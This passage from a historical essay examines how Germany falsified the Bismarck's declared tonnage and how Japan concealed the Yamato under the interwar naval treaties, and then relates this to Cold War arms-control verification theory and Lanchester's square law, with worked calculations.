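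By early 1937 some officers in naval intelligence were arguing against the Director's reading, but their doubts did not displace the official view. Maiolo (1996) examined the Admiralty's technical intelligence on the German navy between 1936 and 1939, and his title, *'I Believe the Hun is Cheating'*, appears to quote one of the doubters. The historian Wesley Wark (1983) treated the Baltic theory as a myth in *Baltic Myths and Submarine Bogeys*.

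The doubters were at a disadvantage because they had only indirect evidence. The Director of Naval Construction had an innocent explanation that fitted every declared dimension, and as the navy's chief designer he had more authority on questions of weight than an intelligence officer. His office had also been right to disbelieve Japan's figures for the *Mogami*. But the *Mogami* was 29 per cent over her declared weight, and the Admiralty's constructors seem to have missed the *Bismarck*'s smaller excess of 19 per cent.

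The Admiralty also had a motive to accept the figures. It had wanted the agreement to get them, and admitting they were false would have meant admitting that it had gained much less than it thought. There is no direct evidence that this motive influenced the Director, and his reading was reasonable enough without it.

Wark and Maiolo draw different conclusions about British policy from such mistakes. Wark (2010), in *The Ultimate Enemy*, argues that faulty intelligence assessments were crucial in shaping appeasement, while Maiolo regards the naval diplomacy as rational. Maiolo has the better case on the agreement itself, because the 35 per cent ratio was useful to Britain even if each German battleship was a fifth too heavy. Wark's criticism applies better to what followed. If the Admiralty had known the *Bismarck*'s true weight, it could have planned for a stronger opponent from 1936, instead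 of meeting one in 1941, when the *Bismarck* sank the *Hood*.

At Nuremberg, Raeder agreed with his lawyer's suggestion that secrecy had been pointless, since any expert who saw the *Scharnhorst* would know that she weighed more than the 10,000 tons of the old pocket-battleship design. But an expert could not so easily see that she weighed 31,300 tons rather than the declared 26,000.

### The Nuremberg evidence

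The ACDA study of 1968 mentions that the Nuremberg prosecutors accused Germany of building capital ships above the agreed limits and more submarines than allowed, then says that the evidence "did not corroborate these charges". That statement follows a remark about the rules of submarine warfare, so it might refer only to those. But the same page lists the Anglo-German agreement among the treaties that signatories appear to have honoured.

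The study was wrong about tonnage. The prosecution put the captured table in evidence on 27 November 1945 (transcript on the history website PHDN, 1945), and the US government published the table in 1946. When his own lawyer asked Raeder whether he disputed the violation, he answered, "No, in no way." In its judgment, also reproduced by PHDN, the tribunal recounted the duty to notify and treated the breach as admitted. All of this was available when the study was written more than twenty years later.

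Raeder disputed only the motive. He said nobody had originally intended to make the ships 20 per cent larger. Germany would have very few battleships, he said, so the navy wanted them to be as hard to sink as possible and ordered more internal bulkheads, which added steel. The designers had not built a heavy warship for many years and kept having to send the yards new instructions. Germany had reported the weight and draught of the original design and had not updated them as the ships grew.

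Much of this is believable. Japan's *Myokos* also grew well beyond their design, and extra draught was a handicap for a navy based on shallow rivers. Growth could explain why the first notification was wrong, but not why Germany left it uncorrected. When the British prosecutor, David Maxwell-Fyfe, asked Raeder why he had not told London that the ships had come out heavier for defensive reasons, Raeder replied that he could not say.

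The table itself gives a better answer because it also covers the next class, known as H, which existed only on paper in February 1938. The navy expected these ships to displace 56,200 tons and listed three possible weights to report to Britain: 46,850, 45,000 and 43,000 tons. Each had its own false draught, and the draughts fell roughly in step with the weights, so somebody must have worked them out to match. The navy was choosing among these false figures before it laid a keel, so growth during construction can't explain them.

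According to a note under the table, the navy meant to follow one department's advice not to notify a larger tonnage than Britain, Russia or Japan would probably publish soon, so that nobody could hold Germany responsible for an arms race. Raeder said that this referred to the future and that the navy had not wanted to appear to be increasing its offensive power. The note does concern future ships, but the table above it includes the *Scharnhorst* and the *Bismarck*. By 1938, at the latest, the navy was deliberately hiding their true weights from Britain. It is less certain that the navy intended to do so when it first notified the ships.

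His lawyer's other defence was that Britain and Germany raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons in a protocol of 30 June 1938, which he argued resolved the discrepancy. The *Bismarck* did fit within the new limit, but this makes Germany's continued silence harder to excuse. In the ten months before it ended the agreement, Germany could have declared the ship's true weight without admitting that she was too large.

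None of this proves the prosecution's larger claim, that the false tonnages were part of a plan for aggressive war. A navy might hide 6,700 tons of bulkheads simply to keep a rival from building something bigger. The other papers in the file are stronger evidence of hostile plans. In September 1938 Admiral Carls, who commanded the fleet, commented on a draft study of naval warfare against Britain. He wrote that Germany could not become a world power without opposing British and French interests, so it had to prepare for war.

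### The denunciation of April 1939

After Britain guaranteed Poland, Germany ended the agreement in a memorandum of 27 April 1939, and Hitler announced the decision to the Reichstag the next day. WW2DB's *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* (1939), the British reply of 23 June, quotes the German argument that Hitler offered the ratio in 1935 in the firm belief that war between the two countries was excluded for all time. However, Carls had been discussing how to fight such a war seven months before the German memorandum.

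In the memorandum, Germany did not accuse Britain of exceeding any tonnage limit, and Britain had not accused Germany of doing so. The agreement ended over Poland, and Germany had still not corrected the false figures it had sent for the *Scharnhorst* and the *Bismarck*.

Germany cancelled the 1935 ratio, a supplementary declaration of 1937 and Part III of the 1937 agreement. That agreement was modelled on the London treaty, whose Part III contained the rules on advance notice and exchange of information. Germany therefore no longer had to tell Britain anything about the H class, and its navy never needed the three false weights it had prepared.

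## Japan's secret battleship Yamato and the clause that released the other powers

Unlike Germany, which falsified the *Bismarck*'s weight while its agreement with Britain was in force, Japan broke no treaty by building the *Yamato*, a far larger battleship. Japan's notice of withdrawal in December 1934 had freed it from the treaty limits at the end of 1936, and it laid the ship's keel in November 1937. It had no obligation to disclose the ship, which displaced about 64,000 long tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. The old limits had been 35,000 tons and 16 inches. Britain, France and the United States were still bound by the London treaty of 1936, and early in 1938 they had to decide whether rumours about Japanese ships justified dropping its limits.

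### A ship too wide for the Panama Canal

The Japanese navy began planning the Yamato class in the autumn of 1935 and settled the design in July 1936, according to Pyke. The Washington treaty was still in force, but it prohibited building or acquiring such a ship, not designing one.

The *Yamato*'s nine 18.1-inch guns were the largest any navy ever put in a warship. A shell's weight rises with the cube of its diameter, so an 18.1-inch shell weighs about 45 per cent more than a 16-inch shell of the same shape. The designers concentrated the armour over the ship's vital parts and made it thick enough to stop shells from guns like her own at ranges of 20 to 35 kilometres. Her top speed was 27 knots.

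Japan wanted such a ship because it did not expect to match the United States in numbers. In 1936 Captain Fred Rogers, the American naval attaché in Tokyo, obtained secret testimony that Navy Minister Nagano Osami had given to the Diet, Japan's parliament. Nagano said that freedom from the treaties would let Japan build ships suited to its own needs and so gain an advantage that "obviates the necessity for numerical equality". NavWeaps quotes the testimony from John Prados's *Combined Fleet Decoded*.

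The Panama Canal made the advantage likely to last. An article on the military website Warrior Maven reports that Japan's navy believed the United States would never build battleships too large for the canal. Its locks were 110 feet wide, and the *Yamato* measured about 127 feet across. An American ship that wide would have had to sail around South America to change oceans, a trip of about 13,000 nautical miles from New York to San Francisco instead of just over 5,000. The United States could still have built one and accepted the detour or dug wider locks, but this would have taken years. Japan's navy had a strong reason to hide the ships' size, because the later the Americans learned it, the longer Japan's lead would last.

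### Hiding the hull

Japan hid the *Yamato* and published no figure for her weight. Germany and Italy let foreigners see their ships and lied about the weight, but Japan could not have done this with the *Yamato*. A 35,000-ton ship of her real length and beam would have had only about 55 per cent of her draught, and no naval architect would have believed that figure.

At Kure, where the navy was building the *Yamato*, it put a large fence around the slipway, posted guards and covered the harbour-facing windows of passing trains. The second ship, the *Musashi*, was harder to hide because people in Nagasaki could see into the Mitsubishi yard from the city. The builders hung large curtains around the yard and put up a two-storey warehouse to block the view from the American consulate. They swore the workmen to secrecy, and if a man fell ill, the yard kept his job open so that no replacement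 would see the ship.

The Japanese navy gave technical details only to people who needed them for their work, and barred foreign officers from both shipyards. The first Westerner to see either battleship was the attaché from Germany, Japan's ally, who visited the *Yamato* in October 1942.

Two of the measures were outright deceptions. The navy officially called the 18.1-inch gun a 40-centimetre (15.7-inch) weapon, so that anyone reading a document about it would assume it was an ordinary battleship gun. It also hid spending on the ships by listing nonexistent destroyers in the published budgets that the Americans relied on. Pyke knows of no other ships for which the navy falsified its budgets.

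Japan's general policy of naval secrecy was clear at the time. In December 1936 the American ambassador reported to Washington that the Navy Minister had told party representatives the navy meant to keep its construction secret. According to the telegram, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1936), the minister thought publishing future plans would draw Japan into naval competition.

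Japanese officials were careful about what they denied. In June 1939 Hanson Baldwin, naval correspondent of the *New York Times*, tried to get a statement that Japan was not building ships of 45,000 tons or more. He wanted to use it to argue against American ships of that size. Some officers were willing to put a denial in writing, but the minister overruled them, and the ministry would neither confirm nor deny the reports. On another occasion a spokesman denied that Japan was building any ship "of 40,000 or 45,000 tons", and one of the admirals present could not help smiling. The denial was true because the new battleships were larger than that.

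### What foreign navies thought they were facing

| Date | Who made the estimate | Tons | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | American attaché, on Japanese designs | 45,000–55,000 | – |
| December 1936 | Attachés in Tokyo, on what was possible | Up to 50,000 | 16-inch or larger |
| January 1938 | British, German, French and Italian attachés | 45,000–46,000, perhaps 50,000 | Twelve 16-inch |
| October 1939 | American attaché | 40,000–43,000 | Twelve 16-inch |
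| October 1942 | US Office of Naval Intelligence | 35,000 | Nine 16-inch |
| December 1944 | US Office of Naval Intelligence | 45,000 | Nine 16-inch |
| Actual | | 64,000 | Nine 18.1-inch |

The estimates got worse for six years. The best early clue came from the British ambassador in Tokyo, who told his American colleague in confidence in December 1936 that Japan was testing 18-inch guns as well as 16-inch ones. The British attaché thought Japan was probably testing them on specially built monitors, small ships that carry very large guns. Such monitors would have violated the Washington treaty, which was due to expire in two weeks. The attaché was probably wrong about the monitors, but the ambassador's report of 18-inch guns was right, or nearly right.

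By January 1938 the attachés no longer believed that Japan was making the larger gun. Captain Harold Bemis, who had succeeded Rogers, asked his foreign colleagues for their views. The Soviet attaché thought that Japan could not make so large a gun without importing machinery. The Italian attaché had heard that one had burst during a test. Bemis himself had expected ships of little more than 35,000 tons, but persistent reports from abroad, especially Italy, led him to review the evidence again. He then told Washington that the ships would be considerably larger.

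A year later the British assistant attaché, visiting Nagasaki, saw welding lights through the screens and used them to estimate the length of the *Musashi*'s hull. He put it at more than 720 feet, but it was 839. The weight of similarly shaped hulls rises with the cube of their length, so a ship shaped like the *Musashi* but 720 feet long would weigh about 40,000 tons, more than a third less than the real ship. The American attaché estimated 40,000 to 43,000 tons that October, though he may not have calculated it this way.

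The estimate of October 1942 was the worst, and better information may have caused it. In August, American forces had captured a document on Tulagi, in the Solomon Islands, with a crude drawing of the ship that showed nine guns instead of twelve. Nine was correct, but the newest American battleships also had nine guns, of 16-inch calibre, and displaced 35,000 tons. Anyone who still believed that the *Yamato* had 16-inch guns could conclude that it was the same kind of ship.

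Historians once attributed American errors about Japan mainly to racism. Thomas Mahnken's *Uncovering Ways of War* (2002), which Pyke follows, gives more weight to Japanese secrecy, rapid changes in technology and "mirror imaging", the assumption that an opponent will do what one's own side would do. The estimate of twelve 16-inch guns fits mirror imaging well, because American designers were moving towards the same armament. The naval writer Fletcher Pratt argued that Japan would choose 16-inch guns because the United States had.

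Secrecy left analysts with little evidence, but new evidence did not always correct their estimates. In February 1944 an American reconnaissance aircraft photographed one of the ships at Truk, Japan's main base in the Carolines. Photo interpreters correctly judged that her guns were 18-inch, and ship designers calculated that she must displace at least 60,000 tons. The designers then argued that such a ship would be impractical, and the Office of Naval Intelligence kept listing her guns as 16-inch.

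American intelligence did better when it could intercept communications about a ship's performance. In 1936 it listened in on the trials of the rebuilt battleship *Nagato* and learned that she could make 25 knots, not the 23.5 the U.S. Navy had assumed. The navy therefore raised the required speed of its next battleships to 27 knots. No comparable intercept revealed what guns the *Yamato* would carry before the Americans had to decide how large to build their ships in response.

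### The first release: guns, April 1937

Later accounts often confuse two separate provisions of the 1936 London treaty. One applied only to gun size and would return the limit from 14 inches to 16 unless all five Washington powers accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937.

Britain tried to persuade Japan to accept a 14-inch limit on guns. Cordell Hull, the American Secretary of State, described the plan early in 1937 in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. The British would tell Tokyo that every other important naval power had agreed to the limit, with an exception for two Soviet ships, and that Japan had to decide whether to be the only one opposed. They would also ask Japan to do nothing that might force the others to use the escalator clause and so bring down the whole treaty system.

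Japan refused at the end of March. The limit returned to 16 inches, and the United States had to choose guns for two new battleships (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*). It chose 16-inch guns, which the designers had allowed for from the start. Britain kept 14-inch guns for its new *King George V* class because changing the design would have delayed ships it badly needed.

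This provision was easy to apply because Japan's failure to accept the limit by a fixed date was enough to trigger it, so nobody had to find out what Japan was building.

Tokyo then stopped providing information. That spring the British attaché gave the Navy Minister Britain's naval estimates and asked whether Japan would do the same. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State* reported in June that the Japanese had promised to think about it but had not replied. The same month, the First Lord of the Admiralty, Alfred Duff Cooper, told the Commons that Britain had no information from Japan about its battleship plans, according to Papers Past's *Naval Armament Programmes*.

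### The question put to Tokyo, February 1938

The second provision, Article 25, covered the size of ships as well as their guns. If a state outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the limits, each party could depart from those limits as far as its own security required. A party that planned to do so had to tell the others what it intended and why. The parties would then consult to keep the departures as small as possible, and after three months that party was free to act.

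Article 25 thus depended on facts about foreign ships, and Japan was hiding its own. On 5 February 1938 Britain, France and the United States sent Tokyo similar notes asking whether it was building outside the limits. Unless Japan gave an assurance by a set deadline that it was not, the three powers would have to assume that the reports were true and claim their freedom to build larger ships. Grew had suggested such a formal inquiry fourteen months earlier, when his attaché concluded that informal questions would get nowhere.

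Japan answered on 12 February. Anthony Eden, then Foreign Secretary, told the Commons that it had declined to give information or assurances, or to discuss future limits on tonnage and guns (Hansard, 1938). It was willing to talk if limits on total fleets came first. Papers Past's *Naval Building* reports Japan's complaint that the notes unfairly implied it was violating treaties it had never signed.

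Japan's complaint was partly fair, since it owed nobody an answer. It also denied that its silence proved anything. Americans had probably been wrong to infer from Japan's secrecy about its Pacific islands that it had fortified them, but a similar inference from its silence in 1938 was correct.

Shortly afterwards the Japanese ambassador in London went to the Foreign Office on his own initiative and asked what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. Herschel Johnson, the American chargé, reported the answer in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*. Japan would have to state that it had not built, was not building and did not intend to build anything outside the treaty limits. It would also have to give its maximum tonnages and calibres and promise a warning before any change. It could do all of this confidentially.

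By then the *Yamato* had been under construction for almost four months, so Japan could have given this assurance only by lying. A lie might have worked for a while, because the three powers had little evidence to disprove it. Japan refused instead, which was more honest than Germany's false figures and gave the other navies a clearer warning.

### Acting without proof

The French were the least willing to act. At a meeting in London on 1 March, their counsellor, Roger Cambon, read a statement saying that France had been unable to "ascertain with certainty" that Japan was building or about to build ships above 35,000 tons. France feared that if Britain and the United States dropped the limit, Germany and Italy could build larger ships too, and France would have to pay for ships to counter them.

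Hull too conceded, in a telegram that President Roosevelt approved, that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship outside the limits (*The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, 8 March 1938). He therefore saw a serious objection to using Article 25. He preferred Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstance affecting a party's security. Under that article the United States could rely on Japan's refusal to say what it was building, which it could prove.

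Within days the Secretary of State gave way, provided the other parties agreed. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed rewording the formal notice to say that Japan's refusal "leaves no alternative" but to accept the reports. The British notice used much the same reasoning. According to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, it rested on reports that Japan was building or had authorised such ships, together with Japan's refusal to give assurances.

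The governments based their decision on a letter from Tokyo rather than on proof of the size of the hull in Kure. The treaty set up no court to review a departure, and each party judged for itself whether its security required one. This made the clause usable without inspectors, but the three powers would also have raised the limit if the reports had been false and Japan had been keeping quiet about ordinary 35,000-ton ships.

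### A new limit of 45,000 tons

After giving notice at the end of March, the parties disagreed about what should replace the old limit. Moffat explained in *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* that the American navy wanted to act alone and keep complete freedom, while Norman Davis, the diplomat who had led the American delegation in London, wanted to act with Britain. Hull at first rejected any upper limit on ships or guns.

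The British and French pressed for a limit on battleship size. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* describes the talks on 12 April, at which Admiral Chatfield, the head of the Royal Navy, argued that even a high limit was better than none. Britain's agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union obliged it to tell them its new plans. The French thought that without a limit the continental navies would build larger battleships, and might then want larger ships of other types.

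In May the Americans accepted a limit of 45,000 tons. Hull told the embassy in London that this was the lowest figure the United States could accept, based on a careful study of American needs. If Britain would not agree, each power could do as it liked. Britain, France and the United States signed the protocol on 30 June, less than five months after Japan's refusal. It left the gun limit at 16 inches. According to Hansard, Duff Cooper told the Commons that day that Britain would not go above 40,000 tons.

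The clause had kept the treaty in force by changing one limit and leaving the rest in place. But the new limit was only 70 per cent of the *Yamato*'s weight, and the treaty still ruled out guns as large as hers. If the three powers had known what Japan was building, they would have seen that no ship the treaty allowed could match her.

Malcolm Muir's 1990 article *Rearming in a Vacuum* argues that ignorance of the *Yamato* left the United States arming against "irrelevant benchmarks", such as expiring treaties and British ships it would never fight. Pyke agrees in part, but points out that American designers were more concerned with speed. They wanted battleships to escort aircraft carriers and protect them from Japan's older fast battleships of the *Kongo* class. Hull's explanation of the 45,000 tons supports Pyke, because Hull cited American needs and gave no estimate of a Japanese ship.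 A correct estimate might have changed the figure less than Muir implies, particularly because the Americans still wanted ships that could pass through the Panama Canal.

Building larger battleships took much longer than agreeing to allow them. Japan commissioned the *Yamato* in December 1941. The first American battleship under the new limit, the *Iowa*, entered service in February 1943, five years after Japan's refusal, and four ships laid down shortly before her kept to the old 35,000-ton limit. Britain began two 40,000-ton ships in 1939 and never finished them. The only American design that could have fought the *Yamato* on equal terms was the *Montana* class, with twelve 16-inch guns and a hull too wide for the Panama Canal's existing locks. The navy repeatedly delayed building it because the steel went to aircraft carriers, and cancelled it in July 1943, before American intelligence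 had determined the *Yamato*'s size.

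## What a violation is worth with and without assured retaliation

The naval powers never worked out how much cheating they could safely miss. American strategists did this for nuclear weapons around 1960 and concluded that a state could miss a good deal of cheating if enough of its own weapons were certain to survive an attack. No navy of the 1920s and 1930s could count on enough of its ships surviving, and the arithmetic of a fleet battle left much less room for error.

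### How surviving weapons ease inspection

In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) compared a stable nuclear balance to the old custom of exchanging hostages. Each side's missiles can reach the other's cities, so each has a reason to keep the peace. This works only if the missiles would survive a surprise attack. Schelling therefore wanted arms control to protect retaliatory weapons and restrict the weapons best suited to destroying them, whereas most supporters of disarmament simply wanted fewer weapons.

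His arithmetic shows why fewer missiles could be worse. Suppose a state needs 100 missiles left after an attack to deter it, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the state's missiles.

| Missiles the state has | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles he must fire | Missiles he must hide, if the treaty allows him the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Just over half | Just over 200 | A handful |
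| 400 | Three-quarters | More than 800 | More than 400 |
| 800 | Seven-eighths | More than 2,400 | More than 1,600 |

The last column is calculated by subtraction from Schelling's figures. A rival could upset the balance by hiding a handful of missiles if each side had 200, but would have to hide twice as many as the treaty allowed if each had 800. At that higher level, inspectors could miss a few dozen without harm.

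Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin built this into a general theory in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Inspectors need to detect only cheating large enough to benefit the cheater, not every hidden weapon. When both sides' forces can survive an attack, cheating has to be on a large scale to bring any benefit.

Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who became President Kennedy's science adviser, turned the argument into a plan for negotiators. In *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, he argued that the number of missiles a rival could hide sets the minimum size of a safe deterrent. Better inspection lowers that number and so permits smaller forces. Later writers drew this relationship as the "Wiesner curve", on which the inspection needed rises as the permitted forces shrink.

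Wiesner meant his plan to settle a dispute that had blocked agreement for years. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would find targets for American bombers while those bombers were still in service, and the Americans would not disarm without inspection. Wiesner proposed to start with large forces and few inspectors, then cut the forces and add inspectors as confidence grew.

He reported that physical measurements of past production would leave between 50 and 500 large nuclear weapons unaccounted for. A large hidden missile force would be easier to detect, because finding one or two missiles would expose it. If inspectors search a randomly chosen tenth of a country that has scattered 100 illegal missiles independently, the chance of missing them all is less than one in 30,000. If the country has hidden only five, the chance is 59 per cent. Random searches are thus good at catching the large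 violations that matter most, unless the country keeps all its missiles in one place, where inspectors would miss them nine times out of ten.

Wiesner's main example was a force of 200 missiles in concrete emplacements. He calculated that an attacker would need 1,000 missiles, each with an even chance of landing within a mile of its target, to have a 90 per cent chance of leaving no more than ten intact. If the treaty allowed the attacker 200, he would have to hide 800. These figures are not quite consistent with Wiesner's statement that a five-megaton bomb would have to land within about 0.7 of a mile to produce the pressure that such an emplacement could just withstand. A missile of that accuracy would land that close only 29 per cent of the time, and five missiles for each target would leave about 37 survivors. Either he assumed a bigger bomb or the attacker would need nearly 2,000 missiles,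 which would strengthen his case.

Better accuracy would weaken it much faster. The number of missiles an attacker needs is proportional to the square of the distance by which they miss, so halving that distance would reduce the number from 2,000 to about 500. Counting missiles under a treaty would not reveal this change. Wiesner warned that figures for accuracy were hard to get and "dangerous to trust completely".

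### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

In *Arms inspection*, Lawrence Finkelstein (1962) described a choice between inspection that catches only violations large enough to upset the strategic balance and inspection that catches almost every violation. An American proposal of that year would have cut weapons by 30 per cent over three years, a tenth each year. If the Soviet Union had kept none of its promises in a given year, the United States would have been less than 10 per cent worse off. Finkelstein thought that both sides could tolerate this risk, but added that the same violation would bring a greater advantage later, when fewer weapons were left.

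He also saw that inspection that missed small violations might be safe and still fail politically. Inspection has to reassure legislatures and the public as well as general staffs, and the American Congress was unlikely to accept an assurance that the Soviet Union could cheat only a little.

American officials adopted the wide-mesh test for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union and called it "adequate" verification. Defending the second SALT treaty before the Senate in 1979, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained that the test was whether the United States could identify cheating large enough to pose a significant risk, and do so in time to respond.

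Schelling's reasoning also shaped the limits. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay on the origins of the talks, explains that negotiators wanted totals so high that only a violation "too large to be hidden" could overwhelm them. The drawback was that high totals left each country with thousands of weapons.

The Reagan administration thought "adequate" verification too lax and demanded "effective" verification. In 1988 its adviser Paul Nitze told the Senate this meant that the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit. He was speaking about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty, which banned a whole class of land-based missiles. His test was nearly the same as Brown's. The practical difference was that the INF treaty let inspectors visit bases and factories, which the SALT agreements had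 not.

The INF treaty left both countries with thousands of longer-range warheads, which gave them a margin of safety against violations. A few hidden intermediate-range missiles could hit little that the Soviet Union could not already hit, and they could not disarm the United States. Wiesner's reasoning implies that a total ban needs the strictest inspection of all, but these remaining forces made the INF ban less dependent on it.

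Both terms leave room for argument about what counts as significant. In a 1985 study for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Allan Krass observes that some claims that a ban cannot be verified look like "a cover for opposition to an agreement". He accepts that most proposals also raise genuine doubts, and that the two are hard to tell apart.

Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*, describes two kinds of treaty that do without verification, those whose parties trust each other enough and those whose violations would be too obvious to hide or too unimportant to matter. The naval treaties had no inspectors, but the admirals did not trust each other very far, and violations were not obvious. The powers were therefore right to do without inspectors only if an overweight ship mattered little.

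### A hundred hidden warheads

An example shows how much protection surviving weapons give. A state has 400 single-warhead missiles in silos and another 400 warheads on submarines at sea. A treaty allows its rival the same 800 warheads, but the rival secretly builds 100 more. Each warhead fired at a silo has an independent 70 per cent chance of destroying it, and the rival cannot find the submarines.

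If the rival keeps to the treaty and fires one warhead at each silo, 30 per cent of the silos, or 120, survive. Including those on its submarines, the state then has 520 warheads left. With the 100 hidden warheads, the rival can fire a second time at 100 of the silos. About 99 silos then survive, and the state has 499 warheads left.

| Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | One fired at each silo | The same, plus 100 hidden | Two fired at each silo | The same, plus 100 hidden |
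|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 600 | 575 | 500 | 488 |
| 70% | 520 | 499 | 436 | 430 |
| 90% | 440 | 431 | 404 | 403 |

The last four columns show the state's surviving warheads, including the 400 at sea. *Time*'s essay doubts that an attacker would risk a first strike with fewer than two warheads for each target, so the right-hand side is probably more realistic.

The cheating never reduces the state's surviving warheads by more than 25, because the extra shots often hit silos that the first shots have already destroyed. A rival who can still expect more than 400 warheads in retaliation has gained nothing he can use. He might do better to keep the hidden warheads in reserve, but if he fired all 800 legal warheads at the silos, he would have only the 100 hidden ones left to threaten with, while the state would have 436.

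Several changes to the example would overturn this result. The 400 warheads at sea are on only a few submarines. If there are five, each carrying 80, a rival who learns to find and sink one does almost four times as much damage as he did with 100 hidden warheads. Schelling saw that inspection could increase this danger, because inspectors who always know where the retaliatory weapons are can tell an attacker where to aim.

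Missile defences would also make small numbers matter again. If the rival could shoot down 500 incoming warheads, 20 of the state's 520 would get through if the rival had kept to the treaty, and none if it had cheated. Wiesner therefore wanted treaties to ban such defences if they ever looked likely to work.

Putting several warheads on one missile helps the attacker. With ten warheads on each missile, the state would have only 40 silos, and its rival could fire two hidden warheads at each. That would destroy about nine-tenths of the land-based force without using any of the rival's legal weapons.

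Lowering the limits is the most dangerous change. Suppose each side has 50 warheads, all in silos. A rival who kept to the treaty and fired all 50 of his at the other side's silos would leave 15 warheads intact. With 100 more than the treaty allowed, he could fire three at each silo and leave one or two. Whether that difference matters depends on what it takes to deter him. Wiesner knew of experts who believed that Soviet leaders would accept the loss of a third of their people in return for world domination, in which case deterring them would take 100 or 200 surviving missiles. Wiesner himself thought the prospect of losing their main cities would deter them, so even a few surviving missiles would be enough.

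All these calculations assume that a surviving warhead would reach its target. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, lists six conditions that a retaliatory force must meet, and surviving the attack is the second. The force must also be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, receive the order to fire, have enough fuel to arrive, get past the defences and destroy a target that may be sheltered or evacuated. If an attack on the command system could keep the order from reaching the submarines, the 400 warheads at sea would not deter an attacker who knew this. American experts of the time also misjudged their own forces. Wohlstetter found a widespread belief that a third of the American bombers were always in the air, when the true figure was about 4 per cent.

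### The square law

Two battle fleets have no such cushion, because the ships that fight the battle are also the ships at risk. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published a simple rule for such contests in 1914. If every ship can fire at every enemy ship, each side loses ships at a rate that depends on how many enemies are still shooting. An extra ship therefore helps twice. It does damage of its own, and it draws fire that would have hit the others. The result is

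fighting strength = quality × number²

If the ships are of equal quality, the larger fleet ends the battle with a number of ships equal to the square root of the difference between the squares of the two fleets' sizes. Ten ships that fight nine would sink all nine and have about four left, because the square root of 19 (100 minus 81) is about 4.4. Finkelstein thought either nuclear power could tolerate a 10 per cent disadvantage, but a navy with that disadvantage would lose its whole fleet.

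If a fleet's strength is measured as the square of its number of ships, ten ships against six is 100 to 36, and ten against seven is 100 to 49. The six ships would each have to be 36 per cent better to match the strength of seven. If they are each 15 per cent better, their combined strength is about 41, equivalent to 6.4 ships.

The last column of the table below divides the ten American ships into two groups of five, which Japan meets one after the other.

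| Japan's fleet, against ten American ships | Strength | American ships left after one battle | American ships left after two battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ships | 36 | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Six ships, each 15% better | 41 | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| Six ships, each with 15% more firepower and 15% more staying power | 48 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Seven ships | 49 | 7.1 | 1.0 |

### Why 70 per cent seemed safe

The table shows why Japan's planners cared about a difference of ten percentage points. Against a united American fleet, Japan loses heavily at either ratio. If it can fight the American fleet one half at a time, seven ships almost achieve a draw, because 7² (49) is nearly 5² + 5² (50), while six ships clearly lose. On these assumptions, Japan would break even at about 71 per cent of American strength.

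The planners may not have got their figure this way. Satō Tetsutarō and Akiyama Saneyuki, who taught at the Naval Staff College, developed the 70 per cent doctrine in the years after the Russo-Japanese War, before Lanchester published. They started from a rule of thumb that an attacking fleet needed to be 50 per cent stronger than the defender. At a 70 per cent ratio, an American fleet would be 43 per cent stronger than Japan's, just below that threshold. At 60 per cent, it would be 67 per cent stronger, which is above it. At Washington, Vice Admiral Katō Kanji, the Japanese delegation's chief naval expert, called 70 per cent the minimum for Japan's security, but Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō overruled him.

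The doctrine was already partly out of date, because the United States had moved most of its battleships to the Pacific after the war and Japan could no longer expect to meet them in two groups. The Japanese navy planned instead to wear the Americans down on their way west, with submarines, night torpedo attacks and later aircraft from island bases, before a final battle between the main fleets. To make that battle even, it would have to put three in ten American ships out of action if its own fleet was 70 per cent the size of the American one, and four in ten if it was 60 per cent. If Japanese ships had been 15 per cent better, the four in ten would have fallen to 3.6.

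The doctrine mattered even if it was wrong, because a government that believes it can win may start a war. By the Japanese navy's count, it had about 70 per cent of American tonnage at the end of 1941. It expected that share to fall to about half in 1943, once new American ships began to arrive. Its leaders used those figures to argue that Japan should fight soon or not at all. But cheating contributed little to the 70 per cent ratio, which resulted mainly from years of American underbuilding and Japan's freedom to build after 1936.

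### What fifteen per cent more weight was worth

The assumption that 15 per cent more tonnage makes a ship 15 per cent better is only a convenient middle value. In Lanchester's rule, a ship's quality is its firepower multiplied by its staying power. If the designer spends the extra weight only on protection, and staying power rises in proportion to the ship's total weight, quality rises by 15 per cent. If he enlarges the whole ship, giving it 15 per cent more of both, quality rises by 32 per cent. Six such ships would be as strong as 6.9 unenlarged ones, which would almost close the gap. A uniform excess of 17 per cent would close it, as the comparison of Japan's and America's total tonnage suggested. If the extra weight is accidental growth that pushes the armour belt underwater, the ship may be no better.

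An excess of 15 per cent could thus be worth between nothing and nearly the whole difference between a 60 and a 70 per cent ratio. For most of the overweight ships, the value was in the lower half of that range. Much of the *Bismarck*'s excess went on bulkheads, by Raeder's account, and most of the *Myokos*' excess was unplanned growth. Italy, however, put its cruisers' extra tons into armour.

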